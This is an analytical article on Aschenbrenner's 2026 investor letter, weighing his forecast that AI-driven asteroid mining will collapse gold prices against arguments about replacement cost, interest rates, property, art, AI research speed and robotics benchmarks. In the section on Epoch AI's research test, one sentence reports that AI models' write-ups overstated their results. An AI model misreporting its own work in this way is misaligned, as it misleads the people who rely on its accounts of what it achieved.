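# Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast that asteroid mining will collapse the price of gold

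## The letter and what it says about gold

In a letter to his investors dated 24 November 2026, the hedge-fund manager Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that gold will become plentiful and its price will collapse if progress driven by artificial intelligence (AI) lets people mine asteroids in the early 2030s. Nobody has yet mined an asteroid for metal to sell. For the forecast to come true, AI has to speed up research, the research has to produce machines that can reach an asteroid and work there, the machines have to bring gold back, and the extra gold has to push the price down. The letter is 167 pages long and deals mainly with AI and the companies that profit from it. The passage on gold that newspapers have quoted is two sentences long.

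### Aschenbrenner and his fund

Aschenbrenner entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated at the top of his class at 19, according to Ramesh (2026), in *AI investor loses $30B, warns 2027 could be the last 'normal year'*. His favourite subject there was political economy. In 2023 OpenAI hired him for its "superalignment" team, which worked on how to keep AI systems safe once they become more intelligent than their builders. After the company let him go in 2024, he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay arguing that AI models could be doing the work of AI researchers by about 2027. The essay spread quickly through Silicon Valley, Washington and Wall Street (Holmes, 2026, *This AI milestone is getting big bets from top investors*).

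His hedge fund, Situational Awareness, has the same name as the essay. A hedge fund pools money from wealthy people and institutions, and it may borrow to enlarge its bets. This one bet largely on the infrastructure that AI needs, and Ramesh cites a *New Yorker* profile that puts its return at more than 1,000% between late 2024 and mid-2026. In July 2026 AI shares fell. Because the fund had invested partly with borrowed money, it came close to collapse and sold most of its publicly traded portfolio to Citadel, another investment firm. According to the letter, as reported in *After a 65% loss, Aschenbrenner bets on Anthropic and against Nvidia* (Dina, 2026), the fund lost 67% in July and 65% over the whole third quarter after fees. It was still up 88.5% for the year through September. The quarterly loss and the gain for the year imply that the fund had more than quintupled its investors' money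 in the first half of 2026 and then lost about two thirds of the total.

The fund managed about $40 billion before July, according to *“AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). By 30 September, the shareholdings it must disclose to the US regulator were worth $1.58 billion, according to 晓静's *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (2026), published by Tencent News. Aschenbrenner has since stopped borrowing and suspended short selling (betting that a share will fall). He promised investors "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never."

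This record is weak evidence for or against the gold forecast, because the gains and the loss both came from AI investments over less than two years, while the forecast concerns mining and metal prices at least four years away. His financial interest is more relevant. The fund's largest private holding is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and 凤凰网 reports that the stake has risen about 14.8-fold since early 2025. His wife is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, according to *“AI神童”抛出五大惊人预测* (2026) by the Chinese news agency Cailian Press (财联社). Aschenbrenner therefore stands to gain if investors believe that AI will progress very fast, and that belief is the first step of the gold forecast.

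Aschenbrenner wrote the letter only for his investors. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the quarterly loss on 25 November, and a stock analyst later posted the full text online. Much of the coverage that followed is second-hand. Dina states that The Next Web, which ran the article, had not independently reviewed the letter. *The Independent*, a British newspaper, reported on the predictions for gold and property on 30 November, and other outlets then drew on its story.

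### Superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual work. Aschenbrenner expects it in 2028, and he told his investors that "2027 might be the last year that feels vaguely normal".

He expects it so soon because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. According to 晓静, models already write the code that trains new models, help to look for better algorithms and analyse experimental results. A more capable model can take over more of these tasks, so the next model may arrive sooner. Landymore (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Says Superintelligent AI Is About to Make Gold Worthless*, an article for the technology magazine Futurism, defines the term more narrowly, as a hypothetical point at which models can improve themselves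 without human help. In Aschenbrenner's account, the process is gradual and has already begun.

None of this involves gold directly. After a laboratory trains a better model, somebody still has to design, build and launch the spacecraft. Asteroid mining could therefore take until 2050 even if the letter's case for superintelligence is entirely right.

### Why people hold gold

Gold is the best-known safe-haven asset, meaning one that investors buy because they expect it to hold its value when other assets fall. It pays no interest or dividends, and its appeal is partly that it is nobody's debt. King (2026), in the investment newsletter *Gold, Credit, Character… and the AI Economy*, explains this with the banker J.P. Morgan's testimony to Congress in 1912, five years after a financial panic: "Money is gold, and nothing else." A bond or a bank deposit, by contrast, is a promise to pay later,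 and it can lose its value if whoever made the promise fails.

Gold's other attraction is its scarcity. A government can print more of its currency, and a company can issue more shares, but nobody can increase the amount of gold quickly, because miners have to find it and dig it out. A bar from space would still be nobody's debt, but asteroid mining would threaten gold's scarcity.

Central banks are among the largest of these holders. They bought 1,082 tonnes in 2022, 1,037 in 2023, about 1,045 in 2024 and 863 in 2025, according to World Gold Council figures in Kitco News' *China is buying every dip and the 'reset' is already here* (2026). At the end of 2025 gold made up about 27% of the world's official reserves, up from 20% a year earlier, while US government bonds made up 22%. Purchases slowed that year, so most of the increase must have come from a higher price for the gold the banks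 already owned. A falling price would shrink the share.

Kitco News put the price of gold near $4,000 a troy ounce on 27 July 2026. A troy ounce is 31.1 grams, so a kilogram at that price costs about $128,600 and a tonne about $129 million. The price changes daily, and the letter came four months later, but a price 20% higher or lower would matter little for asteroid mining, where the doubtful quantities are uncertain by factors of ten or more.

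### The wording of the forecast

Aschenbrenner casts his reader as an investor who keeps failing to find a safe place to put money. The passage, which Landymore quotes, begins with "your long-duration bond portfolio wiped out". Long-duration bonds repay their holders far in the future, and their prices drop steeply when interest rates rise. Then "you park your wealth in gold", as cautious investors often do.

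The person in the letter is doing roughly what Ray Dalio, who founded the hedge fund Bridgewater, was recommending to real investors at the time. In September 2026 he urged his LinkedIn readers to move money out of bonds and into gold (Lange, 2026, *Bridgewater Founder Dalio Urges Investors to Dump Bonds for Gold Allocation*).

According to the second sentence, gold will stop being a refuge if "we are able to mine the asteroids" in the early 2030s thanks to "AI-accelerated technological progress", because "gold will become ample, and prices will collapse". In the rest of the letter, property fares no better than gold, but famous works of art fare better.

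Aschenbrenner wrote what will happen to gold if people can mine asteroids in the early 2030s, not that they will mine them. If no spacecraft has brought back any metal by 2035, his sentence will not have been wrong, because its condition will not have been met. It would be refuted outright only if people became able to mine asteroids on his schedule and gold still stayed scarce or kept its price.

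He hedged only the first half of the sentence, writing that both consequences "will" follow if the condition holds. That is a bolder claim than it looks, because being able to mine asteroids is a much weaker condition than flooding the gold market, which also depends on cost and quantity. A company might manage to extract gold in space at ten times its price on Earth, which would give it no reason to bring any home. It might mine asteroids for water or platinum and ignore the gold. It might return a few tonnes a year, which buyers would absorb without much trouble. In each of these cases "we are able to mine the asteroids" would be true, but gold would not be "ample".

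Apart from the date, Aschenbrenner gave no numbers for his forecast. He didn't give a future price for gold, the tonnage that miners would bring back, the probability that they succeed or the cost of mining. He named no asteroid or company. Press accounts of the gold forecast don't report such figures either. The $500 trillion figure that circulates with it is an estimate of the wealth that superintelligence might destroy across the world's assets, not a forecast for gold.

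"Collapse" could mean very different things. From $4,000 an ounce, a fall of one half would bring gold to $2,000, about where it traded at the start of 2024. A fall of 90% would bring it to $400. An investor might fairly call either a collapse, but the first needs far less new metal, and refuting the second would not refute the first. The forecast also gives no probability. Aschenbrenner's confidence about superintelligence in 2028 suggests that he takes asteroid mining seriously as a prospect for the following decade, but we can't tell whether he would put its probability at 10% or 70%.

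### How the press reported it

Several outlets turned this into a stronger claim by using the word "worthless", which came from journalists, not Aschenbrenner. Ramesh used it on 30 November in a summary of the letter's predictions, and it appears in the headline of Landymore's 2 December article. "Worthless" suggests a price near zero. Aschenbrenner's own words, "ample" and "collapse", fit a metal that is cheap but still has buyers, like copper or aluminium.

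Landymore also opened with a joke that readers might as well start selling their bullion now, and attributed the whole sentence to Aschenbrenner. Three days later, InternetUA's *Золото може знецінитися* (2026), a Ukrainian news article citing Futurism, reported as fact that Aschenbrenner had called on investors to sell gold. The two sentences of the letter contain no such call. The article's translation kept the passage's "if" but dropped the words "AI-accelerated", so the condition in Ukrainian covers any technological progress.

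Other outlets dropped the condition. 财联社 listed the end of gold's scarcity first among five predictions and told readers that asteroid mining will become more practicable by the early 2030s, after which large amounts of gold from space will enter the market. The Moscow radio station Говорит Москва, in *Бывший сотрудник OpenAI предсказал падение цен на золото и жильё*, likewise reported that Aschenbrenner simply expects a sharp fall in the early 2030s, because technology will make it profitable to mine metals on asteroids. The word "profitable" is the station's, though it is a better condition than the letter's "able", since profit would be the reason to bring the gold to market.

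The date also changed in 东方财富网's *前 OpenAI 研究员阿申布伦纳预警“人工超级智能”* (2026), a summary of the *Independent* story carried by the Chinese finance portal Eastmoney. The summary says commercial asteroid mining will become a reality by the end of the 2020s, several years earlier than the "early 2030s" in the quoted sentence. It is otherwise more careful than the original, stating that gold may lose much of its value, and only if miners choose gold-rich asteroids.

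The gold passage doesn't mention robots, though the letter discusses them at length elsewhere. Landymore and 财联社 both mention them in connection with property, where they would put up buildings cheaply and move industry away from the cities. According to 财联社, Aschenbrenner added that industry might eventually leave the Earth, which is the closest the reported text comes to describing robots working in space. Robots are a sensible guess at how the asteroids would be mined, but the quoted sentence would be just as true if astronauts did the digging.

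东方财富网 also contrasts Aschenbrenner with well-known commodity strategists, who expect gold to rise. They argue that technology shares are overpriced, and that when these crash, investors will move to older stores of value such as gold and property. The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because the strategists describe what happens if AI companies disappoint their shareholders, while Aschenbrenner describes what happens if AI exceeds almost everyone's expectations. Both could be right in turn, if a crash lifts gold in the late 2020s and cheap metal arrives from space some years later.

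## How the letter links robots to the value of gold, property and art

Aschenbrenner's forecasts for property, gold and art all depend on replacement cost, the cost of producing an equivalent asset today. Suppose a warehouse sells for $10 million, and a builder can put up an equally good one next door for $6 million, land included. Builders will keep adding warehouses as long as they can profit from the difference, and the added supply will eventually bring the price down to about $6 million. If robots then cut the cost to $2 million, the price of existing warehouses will fall to about that level too, whatever their owners paid for them.

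An asset can sell for much more than its replacement cost only while something stops people from producing more of it. Aschenbrenner expects AI and robots to remove many such obstacles. The price will fall only if buyers accept the new asset as equal to the old one and producers can make a lot of it at the lower cost.

He applies this reasoning at greatest length to companies. 虎嗅网's *周末两条刷屏内容都关于Anthropic，人类工作终结* (2026), an article on a Chinese business and technology site, reports that the letter puts the market value of US non-financial companies at about $77 trillion. Physical assets account for about $28 trillion of this, and the intellectual property in the companies' accounts for about $5 trillion. The other $44 trillion, which appears on no balance sheet, is mostly what investors pay for the knowledge of a company's staff and for intellectual property that accountants don't count. If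 AI can do an engineering team's work for a fraction of its pay, a competitor can reproduce much of this knowledge and intellectual property cheaply. This is why Aschenbrenner wrote, in the passage Landymore quotes, that the chipmaker Nvidia "cannot survive in its current form for more than a few years".

His main evidence about Nvidia, 虎嗅网 reports, comes from Tom Brown of Anthropic. Before the company's stock-market flotation, Brown told investors that Claude had got its software running on chips from Nvidia's rival AMD in three days, a job that used to take dozens of engineers several months. Anthropic sells Claude, so Brown had a reason to pick a flattering case. Still, part of Nvidia's value comes from the difficulty of moving software off its chips, so this is a concrete example of replacement cost falling.

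Unlike moving software, however, mining takes more than a computer. 金融界's *黄金房产不再避险？“AI股神”预测* (2026) cites the semiconductor analyst 朱坎, who objects that superintelligence will excel where answers take almost no effort to check, and that people greatly overrate its power to overcome physical obstacles. He argues that nobody can create an industrial supply chain by writing prompts. Aschenbrenner answers that robots will build the supply chain. His argument that buildings and gold will become cheap therefore depends on robots, unlike his argument against Nvidia's software.

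### Bonds and real interest rates

The investor in the gold passage loses a bond portfolio before buying any gold. 晓静, paraphrasing, attributes this loss to superintelligence, which would push up real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation). The sentence that Landymore quotes gives no cause. Replacement cost can't explain the loss, because a bond is a promise of money on a fixed date and robots can't make such promises any cheaper.

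Fast growth could raise interest rates in two ways. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. Companies that want to build data centres and robot factories also compete for the same savings. There are already signs of the second effect. 虎嗅网 reports that about three quarters of US economic growth in the first quarter of 2026 came from investment in AI data centres and software. It also cites a September 2026 speech by the head of the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, who said that the largest technology companies were spending more on investment than their operations brought in and relying increasingly on debt.

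Economists often summarise the effect on saving with a formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and ρ is people's impatience, the return they would want for waiting a year even if they expected to get no richer. The term θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they grow richer. Economists commonly set it between 1 and 2. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. With θ at 2, the same growth rates give 5% and 21%.

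Higher interest rates lower bond prices because buyers will pay less today for a fixed future sum if other investments offer more. The simplest example is a zero-coupon bond, which makes a single payment on its final date. A bond that will pay $100 in 30 years is worth 100 / 1.05³⁰ = $23.14 when the yield, the annual return to a buyer, is 5%. At a yield of 10% it is worth 100 / 1.10³⁰ = $5.73, about 75% less. The same rise in yields would reduce the price of a ten-year zero-coupon bond by 37% and that of a one-year bond by less than 5%, which is why Aschenbrenner specified "long-duration" bonds.

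"Wiped out" is still strong language for these losses. Most 30-year government bonds pay interest every year, and one that pays 5% a year would lose only about 47% if its yield rose from 5% to 10%, because its holder gets some of the money early. Even the zero-coupon bond would lose 90% only if its yield rose above 13%. A holder who waits 30 years still receives the full $100 if the borrower pays, so the loss is the better returns they could have earned elsewhere.

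The rise in rates isn't certain either. The Ramsey rule describes an average person, and AI might make shareholders rich while employees worry about losing their jobs. Worried employees save more, which pushes rates down. The demand for investment could outweigh that, since a company that expects a 20% return from a robot factory can afford to borrow at 10%. But rising yields don't prove the letter's theory, because ordinary inflation explains at least part of the increase. The US Federal Reserve raised rates in September 2026 for the first time in three years, and its preferred measure of inflation reached 3.3% in October, according to *The silver trade that cost Felix Zulauf 50%* (Szafron, 2026).

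Higher real rates also tend to lower the price of gold. The Swiss investor Felix Zulauf told Szafron that they had partly caused gold's fall of more than a third from its January 2026 peak. An investor who moved from bonds to gold, like the one in the letter, might therefore lose money long before any metal arrived from space.

### Property

According to 财联社, Aschenbrenner says a New York skyscraper is expensive because of its location and the quality of the building. He expects robots to weaken both reasons, because robot crews would make grand buildings much cheaper to replace, and cities would matter less to the economy once industry had moved to deserts and oceans. 金融界 adds that he attributes the premium for big cities partly to the labour and infrastructure available there, but a factory staffed by robots doesn't need to be near a large population.

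Cheap construction is the more believable half of this claim, but it might not make skyscrapers any cheaper. Imagine a tower that sells for $1 billion, of which the land accounts for $400 million and the building for $600 million. Robots then cut the cost of construction by 80%, to $120 million. If the city allows no additional towers and tenants want the space as much as before, the tower still earns the same rent and sells for $1 billion. A developer who could clear the plot and rebuild for $120 million would pay up to $880 million for the land, so the landowner gains the entire $480 million that the robots save.

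Property prices can drop only if people can build much more space nearby or tenants are willing to go elsewhere. The main objection to the property forecast is that nobody can make another plot on Fifth Avenue. Planning laws would also still apply if machines made building cheaper, and residents who oppose a tower today may oppose it just as firmly if robots were to build it.

Aschenbrenner could reply that a plot is desirable mostly because of what surrounds it. Tenants pay for Fifth Avenue because of the offices, shops, trains and people nearby, and robots could build most of those on cheap land. Landymore reports roughly this argument, that if robots can build anything anywhere, being close to other buildings and people is worth less. New York's history counts against a simple version of it. The city lost most of its factories in the second half of the twentieth century, yet Manhattan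 land became far more expensive because office work replaced manufacturing. But Aschenbrenner also expects AI to do much of the office work, and if he is right, people will need some other reason to pay so much to be in Manhattan.

Location may well still matter, because many people live in a city for their friends, the nightlife or the schools, and robots can't move those to a desert unless the people go too. Few people want to be the first to leave. A beach or an old town centre is even harder to reproduce elsewhere, and people who have grown rich from AI may compete for property there. The forecast is therefore more convincing for a warehouse on the edge of a town, where land is plentiful and tenants care mainly about cost, than for a house by the sea.

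Cheap housing may also come later than cheap industrial buildings. The first robots will build data centres and chip factories, according to 虎嗅网's account of the letter. The companies behind those projects would probably pay more for a robot's time than a housebuilder could.

### Gold

Gold meets one condition of the replacement-cost argument better than any building does, because buyers would have no reason to treat new gold as inferior to old. Gold has only one stable isotope, so all its atoms are alike, and refining removes the impurities that might reveal where it came from. A refined bar of asteroid gold would be indistinguishable from a bar of gold mined in Nevada. Natural diamonds can keep some premium over laboratory-grown ones because gemmologists can tell the two apart, but sellers of old gold couldn't rely on such a difference.

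Gold is harder to produce than concrete or steel, which are made from common materials, because it is an element and no chemical process can create it. Physicists have turned other elements into gold in nuclear experiments, but only in minute quantities and at enormous expense. Robots can make gold cheaper to find and extract, but only where it already exists. So for gold, "replacement cost" means the cost of the next ounce from the best deposit anyone can reach, and asteroids matter only if they lower that cost.

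The best argument for the letter's reasoning is that people have run out only of gold that is cheap to extract. Ordinary rock and seawater contain gold at very low concentrations, but extracting it would cost more than the metal is worth. If robots made labour and energy nearly free, some of those sources might become profitable without anybody going to space. The letter's reasoning would then hold for gold even if its prediction about asteroids failed. This route is relevant even to an investor who doubts the asteroid prediction, since the robots would be working near roads, power lines and repair shops.

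Nevertheless, more conditions must be met before robots lower the price of gold than before they lower the price of property. A robot that can lay bricks makes buildings cheaper as soon as it starts work, but it doesn't affect the price of gold until somebody has also found a rich enough source and built the equipment to extract the gold.

### The Mona Lisa

According to 财联社, Aschenbrenner called the *Mona Lisa* perhaps the best asset to buy and hold that he could think of, and regretted that France isn't planning to sell it. 晓静 writes that his reason is that historic art is valuable for its cultural meaning and because no one can reproduce it, and superintelligence can't manufacture several hundred years of history.

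Copies of famous paintings have been sold for more than a century without making the originals cheap. A good print of the *Mona Lisa* costs a few dollars, and a skilled painter can produce a copy that most visitors to the Louvre couldn't distinguish from the original at a normal viewing distance. Even if a robot could reproduce every brushstroke and crack, collectors would still want the panel that Leonardo painted. The replacement-cost argument works best for gold because buyers treat new gold as equivalent to old, but it fails for art because they don't accept a copy as equivalent to the original.

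This explains why the painting wouldn't become plentiful, but scarcity doesn't guarantee a high price. Millions of children's drawings are also unique, and few would sell for much. An old master sells for a fortune because several very rich people want it, so its future price depends on who is rich and what they like. The people who profit from superintelligence may not care for Renaissance portraits, or may prefer to spend their money on other things. According to Landymore, Aschenbrenner is reportedly saving to buy entire galaxies.

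His best reply is that famous works tend to stay famous. The *Mona Lisa* has stayed desirable as the rich changed from French kings to the founders of technology companies. If robots make most goods cheap, wealthy people will have more money left to spend on the few things robots can't make. This argument is strong for the most famous works but weak for the thousands of respectable paintings that collectors buy mainly because other collectors do.

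Interest rates pose a more awkward problem, which the letter's own bond forecast creates. The *Mona Lisa* resembles a bond that lasts forever, in that it never repays its owner. Suppose a collector would pay a certain rent to have the painting for a year, and this rent grows at the same rate as the economy, g. A standard formula then gives the painting's price as this year's rent divided by (r − g), where r is the interest rate.

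Under the Ramsey rule, with ρ at 1% and θ at 1, the gap between r and g is 1% whether the economy grows by 2% or by 10% a year. The price stays at 100 times the rent, and Aschenbrenner is right that the painting holds its value. With θ at 2, the faster growth widens the gap from 3% to 11%. The price falls from about 33 times the rent to about 9 times, a loss of 73%, which is almost as large as the loss on the 30-year zero-coupon bond. To prevent that loss, the rent would have to grow by 18% a year in an economy growing by 10%. That could happen for a while if the richest collectors grew rich much faster than everyone else, but not forever.

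The formula assumes that growth continues at the same rate indefinitely, so the exact losses don't matter much. But it does show a tension in the letter, because real interest rates high enough to wipe out long bonds also threaten every other asset whose value lies mostly in the distant future, including famous paintings and well-placed land. Aschenbrenner predicts that long bonds will be ruined and the *Mona Lisa* will keep its value, and both predictions can hold only if the rich come to want such things much more.

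### The $500 trillion created and destroyed

According to 虎嗅网, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to create more than $500 trillion of wealth and destroy about $500 trillion. Landymore and 东方财富网 report only the loss, which could make readers think he predicts a poorer world rather than a change in who owns the wealth.

虎嗅网 concludes that the net change is close to zero, but "more than $500 trillion" sets no upper limit on the gain. The loss is also hard to check. The $44 trillion of company value that appears on no balance sheet is less than 9% of the loss, and wiping out the value of every US non-financial company would account for only about 15%. Most of the loss would have to come from assets such as foreign companies, property and bonds, so the total depends heavily on forecasts that are less secure than the one about Nvidia.

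"Destroy" is also a misleading word for much of this. If a tower's price falls from $1 billion to $300 million because robots can build another one cheaply, the tower is still standing. Its owner has lost $700 million, and a bank that lent against it may be in trouble, but the next buyer gets the same tower for less and tenants pay lower rents. An earthquake that did $700 million of damage would bring no such gains. Bonds are similar. When rising interest rates push their price down, the investor's loss is matched by a gain for the borrower, who has locked in a low rate. Adding up market prices counts the owners' losses but misses many of the gains to everyone else.

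晓静 concludes from the letter that investors should own either things that will earn back their cost before technology overtakes them or things that technology can't copy. Aschenbrenner's investments in memory chips and computing power are examples of the first kind, and the *Mona Lisa* is an example of the second. Gold pays no income, so it qualifies only if technology can't copy it.

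## From faster AI research to working robots

No existing robot could mine an asteroid, and Aschenbrenner expects AI to do much of the work of inventing one. According to 晓静, he expects AI progress to accelerate in two stages. In the algorithmic stage, which has already begun, AI improves the methods laboratories use to train it. In the physical stage, from about 2028, AI also helps to design chips and build chip factories, and robots gradually take over the construction and maintenance of data centres. Mining robots would have to be developed in this second stage.

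Aschenbrenner expects recursive self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, which companies can then use to work on chips, factories and the software that controls robots. The robots would build more data centres and chip factories, which would supply the computing power for still better AI. Mining is not part of this loop, but a robot that could help build a chip factory would have many of the skills needed for mining.

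### The timeline to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner expects Claude to do half of Anthropic's research and development without human help by June 2027, and 95% of it by November. 凤凰网 reports that he expects automated researchers better than any human at the end of that year and superintelligence in 2028. He admits in a note that he assumed the curve behind the two percentages rather than fitting it to data. The dates therefore depend on his judgement about how fast the share will grow.

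He has better evidence that research is speeding up at all. In February 2026, AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, did about 0.2 hours of work for every hour an Anthropic researcher worked. By the end of August the figure was 19 hours, according to 虎嗅网. Anthropic's engineers each deliver more than 45 times as much code as in 2024. At OpenAI the increase is only about fivefold, and Aschenbrenner doesn't explain the difference. Most of these numbers come from the companies. They also measure how much work the agents do, and some of that work may go into bad ideas.

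METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the progress itself using Anthropic's internal data. 晓静 reports that METR found that by October 2026 the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, and that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. The 45-fold increase in code therefore accompanied slightly less than a doubling in the rate of progress.

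The forecast for 2027 requires a further jump. Aschenbrenner measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. It has grown about tenfold a year. Chips and algorithms each contribute a factor of about three, or roughly half of a normal year's progress. He thinks algorithms now improve at two to three times their old speed while chips improve at the same rate as before. Overall progress is then between (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 and (1 + 3)/2 = 2 times the normal rate, which matches the range he gives.

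His fund's model predicts two to six years' worth of AI progress in 2027, with a median of about three. If chips keep to their trend, three years of progress in one requires (1 + a)/2 = 3, where a is the speed of algorithmic progress relative to normal, so a = 5. That is about twice as fast as he thinks algorithms are improving now. Six years' worth would require a = 11.

### Fifty times the code, twice the experiments

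Aschenbrenner acknowledges the main obstacle, which is that experiments need scarce chips and some of the work still needs human judgement. He says AI researchers may therefore write 50 times as much code but will run only about twice as many experiments. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five for writing code and five for waiting while the chips run the experiments. If AI writes the code 50 times faster, the project takes 5.1 weeks, so the laboratory finishes about twice as many projects. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the experiments would still take five weeks, so a laboratory could automate 95% of its staff's tasks in this way and still work no more than twice as fast.

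For algorithms to improve five times as fast with only twice as many experiments, each experiment would have to contribute about two and a half times as much. That could happen if AI chose better experiments than people do, stopped failing ones early, or found small tests that predict the results of large ones. Aschenbrenner thinks the obstacles will slow the acceleration but not prevent it. Whether he is right depends largely on how good AI becomes at coming up with research ideas, which is a different skill from writing code.

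Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested that skill in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and paid for thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and the models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. Their scores are weaker evidence about invention because they already knew of the human method.

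The newest models also fall short on more ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six of them on real tasks from Epoch's offices, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. A model released in late 2027 may be far better, so neither result refutes the 95% forecast. But both suggest that the half of the work Claude is supposed to take over between June and November 2027 is the harder half.

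The forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, are closer to Aschenbrenner's. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. These experienced forecasters give dates at least as early as Aschenbrenner's. But their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one laboratory. Aschenbrenner relies on the same kind of estimate, so the two forecasts support each other less than if they were based on different evidence.

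Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan object mainly to what is supposed to follow faster AI research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they expect human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects. This argument is stronger against the physical stage than the algorithmic one, because a laboratory can adopt a better training method within days, while a factory needs land, permits and electricity. 虎嗅网 points out that transformers, gas turbines and grid connections take years to arrive. Robots might eventually make the transformers, but the first robot factories will face the same delays as other buyers.

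### RoboDojo

Aschenbrenner expects robotics to have its "ChatGPT moment" late in 2027, presumably an advance as sudden and obvious to the public as ChatGPT's release in 2022. His evidence includes results on a benchmark called RoboDojo. According to 虎嗅网, he reports in the letter that GPT-6 Astra scored about 29 and that Claude Fable 5.2, with no special training for the test, scored about 65 two months later.

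*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 42 simulated tasks for a pair of robot arms. Some test precision, such as pushing tubes into narrow holes, or memory, such as picking out an object that matches one that disappeared earlier along a conveyor belt. Others test long sequences of steps, unfamiliar surroundings, or instructions for jobs that the training examples didn't include. Each control program attempts every task 50 times. Its success rate counts only completed tasks, while its score also gives credit for partial progress.

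In July 2026, the best of 30 robot-control programs succeeded in 8.8% of attempts. Human experts using virtual-reality equipment to move the same simulated arms succeeded in 76%. Most programs did far worse when the researchers changed the lighting, background and clutter on the table. The best July program's score on one group of tasks dropped from 22 to less than 2. In October, *GreenWAM* (2026), a paper on a model designed for robots, reported a success rate of 10.5%.

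Fable 5.2's result is surprisingly high by comparison. 虎嗅网 calls the 65 a score, but *从“刷分”打到“补缝”，机器人新竞赛升温* (2026), a column by 机器最前线 on the Chinese technology site DoNews, describes 64.9% as a success rate, up from 27.6% for the previous model. Either way, a general-purpose model is within about 16 points of the human experts.

But a simulator leaves out dust, glare and many of the ways a grip can slip. RoboDojo also includes 18 tasks on real robot arms, such as inserting a charger, hanging up mugs and putting the cap on a pen. The best program in July succeeded in 12.8% of attempts at these tasks, while human operators succeeded every time. 机器最前线 notes that Fable 5.2's simulated result did not include scores for the real arms.

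More recent figures for real robot arms come from *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), an analysis by Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems. The best language model fully finishes about one in ten of the hardest tasks. Including failed attempts, each finished task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in model fees, so a single attempt must take about three minutes and cost about $12. The cost per finished task would therefore fall steeply if the model failed less often.

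Playground compares each new leading model with the same 2024 model. For two years, the leader's odds of beating it doubled about every five months. Since September 2026, they have doubled about every five weeks. If the faster pace lasts another year, Playground projects that the best model will finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks, compared with about a quarter at the slower pace. A "ChatGPT moment" in late 2027 is plausible at the faster pace but unlikely at the slower one. However, the faster trend covers only three months, and much of the gain came from two models released eight days apart.

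If AI models' new skill at controlling robots is a by-product of general intelligence, superintelligence in 2028 should bring capable robots too. Williams (2026) gives an example in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. OpenAI had promoted GPT-6 Astra for its skill with computers, including 3D modelling. An employee then connected it to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes, and on the fifth try it painted a good copy of a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. But Playground believes that laboratories have since begun training their models specifically for robots, because the newest ones control robots much better than their coding ability would predict. It can't confirm this from public results. If it is right, progress in robotics needs its own data and effort, and could lag behind progress in AI research.

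### Robots at work

Language models also have trouble reacting quickly. A robot's fingers need to adjust their force 20 to 100 times a second to catch an object that is starting to slip, according to 机器最前线, but Fable 5.2 updates its plan only once or twice a second. In a test with a real arm, a language model playing draughts dropped or misplaced pieces 14 times. Engineers can get around the delay by letting the language model plan while a faster, specialised program controls the fingers. One candidate is Nvidia's GR00T 2, which averaged a 95% success rate after five human demonstrations of each task.

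Other tests suggest a similar division of labour. In RoboColiseum, a simulated contest, four general models beat specialised robot programs at following instructions and understanding space, but all four trailed a specialised program at tasks like opening doors and pouring, according to 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until the researchers told it to use the handles. 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 both scored zero for manipulation on Robots' Last Exam, a set of ten workplace scenarios that include making milk tea and coffee.

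Robots already do some unscripted physical work for money. In February 2026, *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain) reviewed the evidence task by task. Warehouse robots could pick up varied goods and unload boxes with more than 99% reliability, and the battery maker CATL claimed 99% for humanoid robots that plug connectors into battery packs. Assembling IKEA furniture was still at an early research stage. In the closest demonstration, a robot positioned the planks while a person put in all the screws. Robots typically worked three to ten times more slowly than people, although working 20 hours a day makes up for some of that.

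Rivière and Denain think the main bottleneck is transfer, the ability to cope with objects and places a robot hasn't encountered before. A warehouse owner can arrange the space to suit robots, but a construction site changes every day. An asteroid would be harder still, because nobody can arrange it in advance or collect training examples there.

Reliability matters more as jobs get longer. A robot that succeeds at each step 65% of the time will complete ten steps in a row only about 1.3% of the time. At 99% per step, it will complete ten steps 90% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time. These figures are too low for stacking bowls, where a robot can often try again after a mistake. They are more realistic for drilling, where a mistake may break the drill.

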